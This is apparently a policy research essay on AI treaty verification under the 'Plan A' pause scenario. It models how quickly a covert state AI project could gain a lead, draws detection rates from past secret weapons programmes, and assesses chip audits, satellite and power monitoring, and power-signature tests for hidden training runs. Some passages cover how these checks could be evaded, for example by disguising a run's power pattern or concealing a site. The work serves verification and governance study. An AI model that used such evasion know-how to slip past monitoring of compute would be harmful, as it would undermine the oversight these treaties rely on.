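Two projects at the same level of capability have roughly the same research productivity. Under the speed law, a covert project with a fraction r of the reference programme's research compute therefore moves at r^e times the reference pace, where e is the research elasticity. If the reference programme would have needed M months to finish the remaining work, the covert project's time to lead is

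T = M / r^e.

This holds even if progress accelerates. When better AI shortens the reference programme's next step from six months to two weeks, the covert project's next step shrinks in the same proportion.

The formula assumes that the covert project's share of compute never changes, that the project passes through the same sequence of capabilities as the reference programme, and that no methods or models reach it from outside once it has begun. It also assumes that the elasticity stays constant, although automation probably raises it. These assumptions are all false to some degree, so the arithmetic below is illustrative.

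### A worked case

Plan A's covert branch has 500,000 H100e, while the rest of the world would be using 100 million for AI research, so the ratio r is 1/200. If the agreement starts when the reference programme is 12 months from the chosen capability, then at an elasticity of 0.5 the covert project needs √200 times as long to do that year of work, or about 14 years.

| Elasticity | 12 months of work, against all AI research (1/200) | 12 months of work, against one laboratory (1/40) | 3 months of work, against all AI research (1/200) |
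|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 years | 3 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.7 | 41 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| 0.78 | 62 years | 18 years | 16 years |

The elasticity in the last row comes from Larsen, who co-wrote the Plan A scenario. In a post on open research questions, also titled *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Since 10^0.78 is about 6, the implied elasticity is 0.78, with a range of 0.54 to 0.90. A value above 0.5 is plausible, since AI does most of the research in an intelligence explosion. But applying an estimate for a tenfold cut to a 200-fold cut is a big extrapolation, and the interval then runs from 18 to 120 years.

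A result as long as 62 years means the project would fail if it had only its hidden chips. It isn't a forecast, because a leak, a theft or a new supply of hardware would probably determine the outcome before then.

The middle columns differ only in what the covert project's compute is compared with. A single laboratory with 20 million H100e for research (a little more than the 15 million in the earlier example) has 40 times the covert project's compute, rather than 200 times. Which ratio to use depends on where M comes from. A forecast of when the leading laboratory will automate research already reflects that laboratory's own chips, which favours 1/40. But the laboratory also learns from its rivals, so some of their chips should count too, and the best ratio is probably between 1/40 and 1/200.

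### How much work might remain

T is proportional to M, so any percentage error in the remaining work produces the same percentage error in T. Plan A assumes roughly twelve months. More recent estimates are similar but start from an earlier date. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year of November 2026. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

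*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI down, provides a rough check. It estimates that a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In its sample disclosure, a company spends 64% of its compute this way. Cutting that share to 15% would slow research by a factor of 2.1 at an elasticity of 0.5, or 3.1 at 0.78. For that slowdown to add a year, the work remaining in January 2027 would have to take about 11 months without the cap in the first case and six in the second.

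These values are less independent than they look. Larsen and Dean helped write Plan A, and Cotra thanks three of its other authors for comments or help with her modelling.

A Chinese project would also have to make up its starting gap. If it began seven months behind, it would have 19 months of work to do, which would take 22 years at an elasticity of 0.5 and a ratio of 1/200. This overestimates the time needed, because catching up takes less effort than work at the frontier.

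### Plan A's estimate and the dispute over it

The main published estimate of the time to lead is in the covert branch of AI 2040. The AI Futures Project puts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes and in 2040 under the agreement. In the branch where China cheats, the covert project reaches AI that outperforms top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044, about 14 years after the pause is fully in place at the start of 2030. *Introducing Plan A* gives a looser figure of "somewhere north of a decade". The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation but treats the consequences in the scenario as predictions, so it is fair to judge the 2044 date as a prediction.

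One reader was baffled that the covert project in this branch would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when nearly all algorithmic insights are public. By their reading, an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, and the pause begins about a year before that. They also noted that expert-level AI is widespread by the later 2030s, so they thought the project should only have to complete the final step, yet it seems to start from something weaker. And they thought China would never sign a pause that left it a year behind.

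The scenario's side replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. The reply left open how much algorithmic progress would leak to the project, which Plan A tries to limit by relying on chips instead. Larsen writes that "many on our team had different intuitions" about covert projects while they were writing, and that substantial uncertainty remains.

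The reply is right about the size of the effect. A "year of work" here means a year's work for 100 million H100e, and the simple formula also stretches it to 14 years at an elasticity of 0.5. But the exact match is a coincidence. At Larsen's own elasticity of 0.78, the formula gives 62 years against all AI research and 18 against one laboratory. It also leaves out leaks, which are what the reader was asking about.

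Leaks are easy to add if one treats them as a second source of progress. Let d be the progress that reaches the project from outside, as a fraction of the reference pace. Then

T = M / (r^e + d).

Plan A spreads roughly one year of racing over the decade from 2030 to 2040, so public research advances at about a tenth of the reference pace. The scenario's transparency plan includes a guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. If all public progress were algorithmic, d would be 67% of a tenth, or 6.7%, and the covert project would need about 7 years at an elasticity of 0.5 or 12 years at 0.78. But most of the progress is supposed to come from chips, which don't leak. With d at 3%, the same elasticities give about 10 and 22 years. Plan A's 14 years falls inside this range.

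The covert project can read the public insights, but they arrive slowly because the treaty holds the research back. This depends on regulators managing to slow public research. If that research ran at half the reference pace with the same leakage, d would be 33%, and the covert project would finish in less than three years at either elasticity.

The point about the last mile is harder to dismiss. Once lawful companies are running expert-level AI, a covert project that obtained the weights could skip most of the development needed to reach that level. In the scenario, this doesn't happen because the weights stay inside secure data centres.

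### What would break the estimate

**A stolen model.** Larsen says the scenario assumes that the companies and governments involved quickly become confident they can prevent weight theft, and resume scaling in January 2030. The date could slip, he says, but the plan depends on them eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, is much less confident about today's security. In July the cybersecurity start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. Harjas argues that a state could steal a superhuman automated researcher and wipe out the American lead.

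Theft reduces M in the formula but leaves r unchanged. If the stolen model saves nine of the 12 months, the remaining three still take 3.5 years at an elasticity of 0.5, or 16 years at 0.78. Harjas has in mind an open race, where the thief can run the model on a whole country's chips, but a covert project would have to run it on 500,000 H100e.

The project could also pose as an ordinary customer and distil lawful expert-level models. Larsen's list of unsolved problems includes setting better limits on what a cheater could gain this way.

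The formula can fail badly when methods and models spread, as present-day China shows. At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, and everyone else had about 17 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, a country with a sixth of its rival's compute would work at 40% of the pace and fall another seven months behind every year. But the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and has not grown steadily. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it may widen to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, still far less than the formula predicts. The comparison is crude, since not all of the 17 million H100e are American or used for research. But Kokotajlo also thinks that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and expects that slowing the United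 States would slow China too.

A treaty that stopped frontier research elsewhere would deprive a covert project of much of this help.

**A changing stock of chips.** Constant compute is an unrealistic assumption over 14 years. If 100,000 of the original 500,000 H100e fail each year, as in the earlier estimate, none are left after five years. By then, at an elasticity of 0.5, the project has done less than three of its 12 months of work, and it never finishes. If instead no chips fail and the project diverts another 350,000 H100e every year, it finishes in under eight years. When the time to lead is long, it therefore depends at least as much on the project's supply of replacement chips as on its opening stock.

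**Secret use of declared chips.** If inspectors missed the misuse of 5% of China's roughly 18 million declared H100e, the covert project would have 1.4 million in total, and the 14 years would fall to about eight and a half. If China openly breached the agreement and used all 18 million, the year of work would take a little over two years, and three months of work would take about seven months.

Plan A makes this problem worse by letting chips accumulate. Larsen cites an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect it to forbidden research if the rules broke down. The scenario addresses this with mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. That deters an open breach but does little about undetected misuse. Larsen suggests that a version of Plan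 A that mainly limited compute would avoid the problem and be easier to enforce.

**A more efficient method.** The covert project need not follow the path that the reference programme would have taken. Suppose it finds a method that cuts the compute needed for both training and experiments by a factor of 100. Its 500,000 H100e then do the work of 50 million, r rises from 1/200 to 1/2, and the year of work takes about 17 months at an elasticity of 0.5. A participant in the online discussion of Plan A noticed that holding algorithms back while the world's stock of chips grows would increase the effect of an easy breakthrough when someone finally finds it. The covert project's own stock doesn't grow with the world's, but the project can still search for breakthroughs that others aren't allowed to look for.

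### Carry the ranges through

With this many uncertain inputs, a single number for T is misleading even if every input is the best available guess. The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates T, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of results at or below a given number of months is the estimated chance that the project finishes within that time.

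A small version of this calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the remaining work is 3, 12 or 24 months, the elasticity is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the ratio is 1/40 or 1/200. That gives 18 combinations, which I treat as equally likely for simplicity.

| Result across the 18 combinations | Time to lead |
|---|---|
| Shortest | 9 months |
| Median | about 8 years |
| Average | about 15 years |
| Longest | 82 years |

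The average is close to Plan A's figure, but the covert project finishes in under five years in seven of the 18 cases (39%). A few very long times pull the average up, but the danger to the compliant side comes from the short ones. That side gains little from knowing that a slow project would take 82 years instead of 40.

Drawing the inputs independently is questionable, because remaining work is short when AI already does much of the research, which is also when the elasticity is probably high. If three months of work always goes with an elasticity of 0.7, 12 months with 0.5 and 24 months with 0.3, the results at a ratio of 1/200 are 10, 14 and 10 years. At 1/40 they are about 3, 6 and 6 years. The extremes disappear because the two inputs partly cancel out. Real inputs won't be linked this tightly, but a simulation that ignores the link will produce too many very short and very long times.

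Theft and breakthroughs need their own branches in the simulation, each with a probability. For example, a 10% chance (again invented) of an event that let the project finish within five years would raise the share of cases that finish in that time from 39% to 45%. The simulation should also replace the fixed ratio with a stock of chips that gains and loses hardware each year, and let the elasticity rise as AI takes over the research. The last step is to add conversion time to each result.

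## Estimate detection latency from past secret programmes

Nobody has yet broken an AI treaty, so there is no direct record of how long a covert AI project stays hidden. The closest evidence comes from states that secretly developed forbidden weapons. Their rivals had much the same tools an AI inspectorate would have (spies, satellites, trade records and inspections), and the same trouble deciding when they knew enough to act.

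### Seven programmes

In this table, a confident finding means at least one government was sure enough to act or formally accuse the other side. An effective response stopped or reversed the programme for some years.

| Programme | Start | First foreign suspicion | Confident finding | Effective response | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | about 1973 | by 1979 | 1989 | 1992, partial | A defector |
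| Iraq, uranium enrichment | about 1982 | late 1980s | 1991 | 1991 | Inspections after a lost war |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | about 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2015 | An exile group, then inspectors |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | about 2006 | by 2009 | 2009 | 2015 | Western intelligence |
| Syria, al-Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2003 | spring 2007 | September 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |
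| North Korea, uranium enrichment | about 1998 | about 2000 | 2002 | none | Procurement records |
| Russia, 9M729 missile | about 2005 | 2008 | 2014 | none | Flight tests, probably with other intelligence |

The dates for al-Kibar and the 9M729 come from American officials. The others are the ones histories of these programmes usually give, and several could be wrong by a year or two. Some also depend on which event counts as the start or the detection. Iran's centrifuge work began in 1985, long before it broke ground at Natanz. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium. It became less sure in 2007, and its doubts ended in 2010, when North Korea showed a working plant to visiting American scientists.

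The Soviet case is the longest. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then expanded its programme behind a network of civilian institutes. After an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments became sure only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme and ordered an end to it in 1992, although foreign inspectors never got into the military laboratories.

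Insiders mattered in several of these cases. The US National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. Inspectors have rarely found a secret site without outside help. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA's basic inspections, which were designed to check declared sites, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Even under its stronger agreements, the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services.

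### Al-Kibar: a response within months

Syria began building a reactor near al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in 2001. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials told reporters how they had found it. From 2001 they had information about meetings between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians, and by 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they didn't know where the work was being done.

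In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images and found a large building that already looked complete from the outside. Syria had added a light roof and thin walls to hide the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and analysts could see no cooling system, ventilation or heavy power supply that would have identified it as a reactor.

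Dozens of photographs from inside and around the building settled the question in spring 2007. Analysts matched the windows, ducts and holes in the walls to the satellite images. The Jerusalem Post's *After a decade Israel admits* dates the Israeli intelligence service's photographs to March 2007. The Jewish Chronicle's *How Israeli jets flew at low altitude to avoid detection in Syria* recounts that on 8 March the service's head told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that Syria was months away from completing a reactor, and that Israel had failed to notice the construction for years.

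Israel asked the United States to bomb the reactor. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that he had high confidence it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because the CIA had found no plant for making its fuel or extracting plutonium. The United States declined, and Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. American officials thought the reactor had been weeks or months from starting up.

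Detection therefore took about six years and the response six months, which left very little time to spare. Israel could respond quickly because it was willing to act alone against a single above-ground building in a country without nuclear weapons. The IAEA did not conclude that the site was "very likely" a reactor until 2011, according to WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018). If Israel had waited for that finding, the detection latency would have been ten years.

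### The 9M729: a response that took years

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001. Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to a 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*.

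Coats described how Russia used a treaty exception that let a party test a missile to ranges beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked lawful alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also testing similar, lawful missiles at the same site.

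By 2008, the United States had noticed Russian activity that worried it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and formally declared a violation in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests two reasons why the declaration took six years. Intelligence analysts may have disagreed about the missile's range, or Russia may not have flown it beyond 500 km until 2012 or 2013.

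The finding did not stop Russia from deploying the missile in December 2016. The treaty's commission met before and after the deployment, in 2016 and 2017, without progress. Russia denied everything and demanded details that would have helped it work out how the United States knew. It admitted that the missile existed only after the United States published the missile's Russian designation in late 2017, and then claimed that its range was lawful. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended in August 2019, five years after the finding, with Russia still in possession of the missiles.

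The United States was patient partly because the stakes seemed limited. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". A government that believed a covert AI project was close to a decisive lead would presumably move faster. Still, the Russian case is a better guide than al-Kibar to a dispute between the United States and China, because Russia was a nuclear-armed power that could deny, delay and threaten to retaliate.

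In both cases, about two-thirds of the detection latency came after the first suspicion (four of six years for al-Kibar and six of nine for the 9M729). With better sensors, the investigations might have started earlier, but most of the delay came from turning a suspicion into something a government would act on.

### From dates to a detection rate

The seven programmes stayed hidden for 16, 9, 2, 3, 6, 4 and 9 years, counting from the start to the confident finding. That makes 49 years of hiding and seven discoveries. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the best estimate of the detection rate is

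discoveries / total years in hiding = 7 / 49 = 1/7 per year,

or about 1.2% a month. This is only a quarter of the 5% a month in the invented example that introduced the central test. The average latency is seven years, and the chance of finding a project within t years is 1 − e^(−t/7), which gives 13% after one year, 51% after five and 76% after ten.

The median latency is six years, slightly below the average, because the Soviet programme pulls the average up. The spread also affects how many projects are found in time to respond. If every project came to light after exactly seven years, none would be found within a five-year response window. If half came to light after two years and half after 12, the average would still be seven, but half would be found within the window. In the table, three of the seven findings came within five years.

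Assuming a constant rate is convenient but may be wrong for the early years. A project with a few planners and no building gives spies little to notice, so the rate probably starts low and rises as the project grows. None of the seven findings came in the first year, but this is weak evidence of a low early rate, because a constant rate of one-seventh a year would produce the same result 37% of the time.

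The response delays are harder to average:

| Programme | From confident finding to effective response |
|---|---|
| Iraq | less than a year |
| Al-Kibar | 6 months |
| Soviet biological weapons | 3 years |
| Fordow | 6 years |
| Natanz | 12 years |
| North Korea | never |
| 9M729 | never |

Two of the delays have no end, so there is no average, but the median is six years. A simulation can assign some chance, perhaps two in seven, that no response works, and otherwise draw the response delay from the completed cases. Iraq's short delay is weak evidence about diplomacy, because Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept inspectors who could destroy what they found.

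The delay for Natanz depends on what counts as an effective response. Iran suspended enrichment for about two years from late 2003, and the exposure of its secret sites may have contributed to its decision that year to halt its formal weapons programme, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. If this counts as the response, the median delay falls to three years, but Iran then continued the work, partly openly and partly covertly. If only physical destruction counts, the delay was 22 years for Natanz and 16 for Fordow, because the strikes of June 2025 largely destroyed both sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

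### How far to trust the rate

With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the average latency would run from about four to 17 years, even if the cases were independent and the detection rate were constant. The cases aren't fully independent, since two are Iranian and several involve the same intelligence agencies. The choice of dates adds uncertainty too. Counting Iran's enrichment programme from 1985 and North Korea's until 2010 raises the average from seven years to more than ten.

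The table omits programmes that nobody found. One can include them by adding their years in hiding to the total without adding a discovery. For example, three such programmes, each hidden for ten years, would change the estimate to 7 / 79 and raise the average latency to about 11 years. The number three is invented, and no one can check how many undiscovered programmes there were.

There are reasons to think few nuclear programmes have stayed secret for good. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that a bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and that new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These arguments apply best to programmes that succeeded, since a state that gave up after a few years has little reason to reveal that it tried. A successful AI project might also be worth keeping secret, for instance if the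 state wants to use its lead for espionage.

The sample could also make detection look slower than it is. Historians write about the programmes that stayed hidden for years, while a scheme that a rival discovered in its first months and stopped with a private warning may never have become public. Most of the nuclear programmes in the table also faced weak inspections. The IAEA has since gained wider powers in many countries, and there is no known case of a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while those powers applied to it. That is encouraging, but hardly any state has tried. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also notes that for 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states where it had those powers.

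### False alarms

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. On the political science site Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass describes this as a major exception. In his study of Cold War intelligence files, American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

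The exception still affected what happened four years later. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's account, in which Hayden deliberately presented the al-Kibar evidence to discourage a strike. His analysts were pleased to have avoided the overreach of the Iraq case. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) likewise concludes that intelligence agencies constrained Bush because they were unwilling to support another big military operation based mainly on their own data.

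In the Arms Control Wonk article, Jeffrey Lewis could not see why anyone was reassured that the CIA had found no fuel plant, since the agency might not have known where one was. He has a point, and the same problem would arise if an intelligence agency found an undeclared data centre but no proof of what was running in it. Waiting for that proof could use up the time available to respond.

A small calculation shows why governments wait anyway. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring catches 90% of cheats and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the values the IAEA uses in planning its strictest checks. If the alarm goes off, the chance that the rival is really cheating is

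(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49%.

Few governments would bomb a data centre or abandon a treaty over a 50% chance that a secret programme exists. A second, independent alarm would raise that chance to 94%, but it might take months or years to arrive. Evidence from unrelated sources helps most, because two satellite images of the same building can mislead in the same way.

### What would be different about AI

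Some features of an AI project should make it easier to find than these weapons programmes. The reactor at al-Kibar had no visible power supply, while a covert project with 500,000 H100e would need about 550 megawatts and a way to remove the heat. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a careful audit of their sales could reveal that chips are missing before anyone knows where the project is. The project also needs scarce experts, whose colleagues may notice when they stop publishing or move away. Any of these experts could defect and expose the project, as Pasechnik did, at least until AI does most of the research.

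These advantages are weaker for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal a facility with 100,000 H100e, but they don't rule it out.

Other features of covert AI training should slow discovery. Nuclear work leaves particles that are hard to clean up. Inspectors who sampled three suspected sites in Iran found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Chips leave nothing comparable, and a project that expects an inspection can delete its files or move its work to another building.

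Forbidden AI work also looks much like lawful AI work. Similar missiles that Russia was allowed to test helped conceal the 9M729, and real civilian research helped conceal the Soviet biological programme. A data centre that trains a banned model can look identical from outside to one that runs a chatbot, so finding a site may not reveal its purpose.

Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies made more mistakes about large and complex nuclear programmes, so bigger projects are not always easier to understand. Agencies may find a big AI project sooner but still misjudge how far it has got, which matters when there is little time to respond.

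On balance, one-seventh a year is a reasonable starting estimate of the detection rate for a large covert AI project that faces ordinary intelligence work and no special inspections. The interval of four to 17 years for the average latency is a better guide than that single figure. The average latency for small projects, or for forbidden work in declared data centres, could easily fall outside the interval.

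### Does AI help the hider or the finder?

All seven programmes began before modern AI, which could change the rate for future ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) think AI helps both states hiding nuclear weapons programmes and those trying to detect them, but may help the hiders sooner. Companies continuously improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and a state can use it to replace experts or design smaller facilities. But detection tools depend on governments and international agencies, which tend to upgrade them only after a crisis.

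They turn this into a model that scores each side's ability. Detection starts at 50 points and hiding at 20. Hiding then improves along an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, while detection rises in two steps of 5 and 4 points over ten years, or in three bigger and earlier steps if governments invest heavily. The gap between the scores determines the chance of discovery, which never falls below 10%. The results below give the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme in a decade:

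| How fast the means of hiding improve at first | Usual detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Double every 3 years | 16% | less than 1% |
| Double every 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| Double every 7 months | 33% | 32% |

Heavy investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slow case but barely reduces it in the fast case. If states also try more often when they expect to go undetected, the risk in the fast case rises to 76%, or 59% with the large upgrades.

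Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and the scores are not measurements. The expected number of undetected programmes cannot exceed 0.45, because the model assumes that there are 0.5 attempts per decade unless success tempts others to try, and that inspectors always catch at least a tenth of them. The fast case reaches 0.40, which is close to that limit, so detection has almost completely failed.

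They support their rate of attempts partly with history. Four clandestine nuclear efforts have come to light since 1991, and counting only the two that began since then gives about 0.06 a year. This is how often new programmes are discovered, so it cannot replace the one-seventh a year above, which is the chance of finding an existing programme. It also leaves out undiscovered programmes, even though the model is meant to predict them.

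Their argument about timing is more useful for an AI treaty. When methods of hiding improve quickly, introducing a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the upgrade does. Inspectors could use general-purpose AI too, to search satellite images or trade records, so their disadvantage may be smaller than in the model. But a covert project that is succeeding would have better AI than the inspectors, and could use it to plan its concealment.

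## Estimate detection latency from AI verification methods

The rate of one discovery per seven years of hiding comes from programmes that faced spies, satellites and mostly weak inspections. An AI treaty could add checks designed for chips and data centres. Nobody has yet used these checks against a real covert project, so estimates of how long they would take to detect one rest on simulations, engineering arguments and judgement.

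Baker and colleagues sort the main verification options into six layers. Three rely on hardware (security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies). The people-based layers could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. A determined state could probably get round the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody does forbidden research. Eight target covert projects, 12 target declared organisations, five target the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop models and methods from spreading.

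### Chip accounting

An audit compares the number of chips that factories have made with the number that inspectors can find. It can reveal a hidden stock of any size if the counting errors are smaller than the stock. Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of noticing a shortage and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the values the IAEA uses for its strictest checks. If the errors follow a bell curve, the shortage must be at least about 2.9 times their standard deviation. To notice 500,000 missing H100e, the standard deviation must be below about 170,000, which is 0.09% of a world stock of 200 million, or just under 1% of the 18 million that China might hold.

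Today's records are far less accurate, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5% of the current stock to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Most of the missing chips are probably not being hidden, since chips in a warehouse or a repair shop can also go missing from the records. An audit also doesn't locate the missing chips. It could take many months, and at the end a government might know only that some chips are missing.

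New chips are easier to track because each one has an expected destination, so inspectors could notice a missing shipment within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible because the industry is so concentrated. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to search for chips hidden before the treaty began. Chip companies already keep sales records, but no international register exists.

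### Satellites and electricity

A data centre gives itself away mainly by its cooling equipment and its steady demand for power. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these signals fade as a site gets smaller:

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | One of 335–1,325 data centres of at least this size, or a factory |
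| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | Any of millions of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

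The 10,000 figure is based on a single study. Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may have better tools. Concealment matters more, but almost no one has tested it in public research.

Satellites are most likely to detect a site while it is under construction. If a covert project builds after the treaty begins, they may detect it within months, before any training starts. A finished building that looks like a warehouse may go unnoticed for years. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that underwater data centres would also be easier to detect during construction. Heat from a submerged data centre would rarely show at the surface, but building one requires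 large steel pressure vessels and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay power cables, and satellites can track both. They think a cheater would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building on land.

Power records produce many false leads. A constant load of 10 MW could be a smelter, a paper mill, a large hospital or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines American officials have identified. Suppose inspectors set aside the declared sites, are left with 1,000 unexplained loads, and can check 100 a year (both numbers are invented). If they check the loads in random order, they will reach the hidden site after five years on average. Power records also miss sites that generate their own electricity. Scher and Thiergart consider such sites possible because the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce a few hundred megawatts.

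Satellite images are available now without the other side's permission, but electricity records usually require cooperation from utilities. IFP still lists unilateral monitoring of AI compute as a capability that American intelligence agencies should develop, so they probably don't have a routine system for it yet.

### Monitoring declared data centres

Inspectors can attach instruments to a declared data centre, so they should detect cheating there much sooner. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal a secret training run. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the site's power draw rise and fall regularly. Chips that answer users' questions handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power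 draw lacks this regular pattern.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated both kinds of work and used a sonar method that can follow a beat even when its tempo drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways they tried to disguise a run, only one worked well, and its strongest form hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings.

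A real run lasts for weeks, however, and the evidence accumulates. The test caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would never have been caught, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the signal was too weak for this test ever to raise an alarm.

In a small trial, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93%, or by 81% with better tuning. If China secretly used 900,000 of its declared H100e (5%) with the 93% increase, it could do as much training as with about 470,000 undisguised H100e. The trial model had only 30 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model has, so the increase at full scale could be quite different.

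The number of false alarms depends on how inspectors use the test. Kimpson and colleagues set it so that an innocent site has about a 0.1% chance of ever triggering it. If inspectors restarted it every day at 1,000 innocent sites, they would get about one false alarm a day. Real sites could produce more, because the test detects a regular cycle of work. Some lawful jobs also have such a cycle, such as running a finished model on a large batch of questions. A treaty that allowed small training runs would cause more false alarms.

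The power data in these tests came from a model of a data centre, and the part of the model that describes ordinary service to users has little empirical support. Results on real hardware may be less favourable. Rahman and Tajdari, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, used readings from the chips' own sensors. Their method identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

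More basically, a meter tuned to find training will miss research that involves no training. AI systems doing a covert project's thinking and programming look from the outside like any other AI systems at work. Scher suggests automatic checks on what the models read and write, and AI reviewers that scan a company's code for forbidden research. Such software partly exists already, but it is hard to prove to a foreign inspector that it ran every time and that nobody tampered with it.

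Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of declared jobs on computers they trust and compare the results. If 1% of the declarations are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false declaration (1 − 0.99^300). The check could therefore work within days once the equipment exists. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to recognise code and data designed to pass the check.

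Scher would also have inspectors examine the code of training runs on declared chips for methods that nobody has published or approved. A covert project might develop a better method on a few hidden chips and then use a large declared data centre to exploit it. The unfamiliar method would expose the project at that point, unless the project also trained its model on hidden chips.

### Inspections

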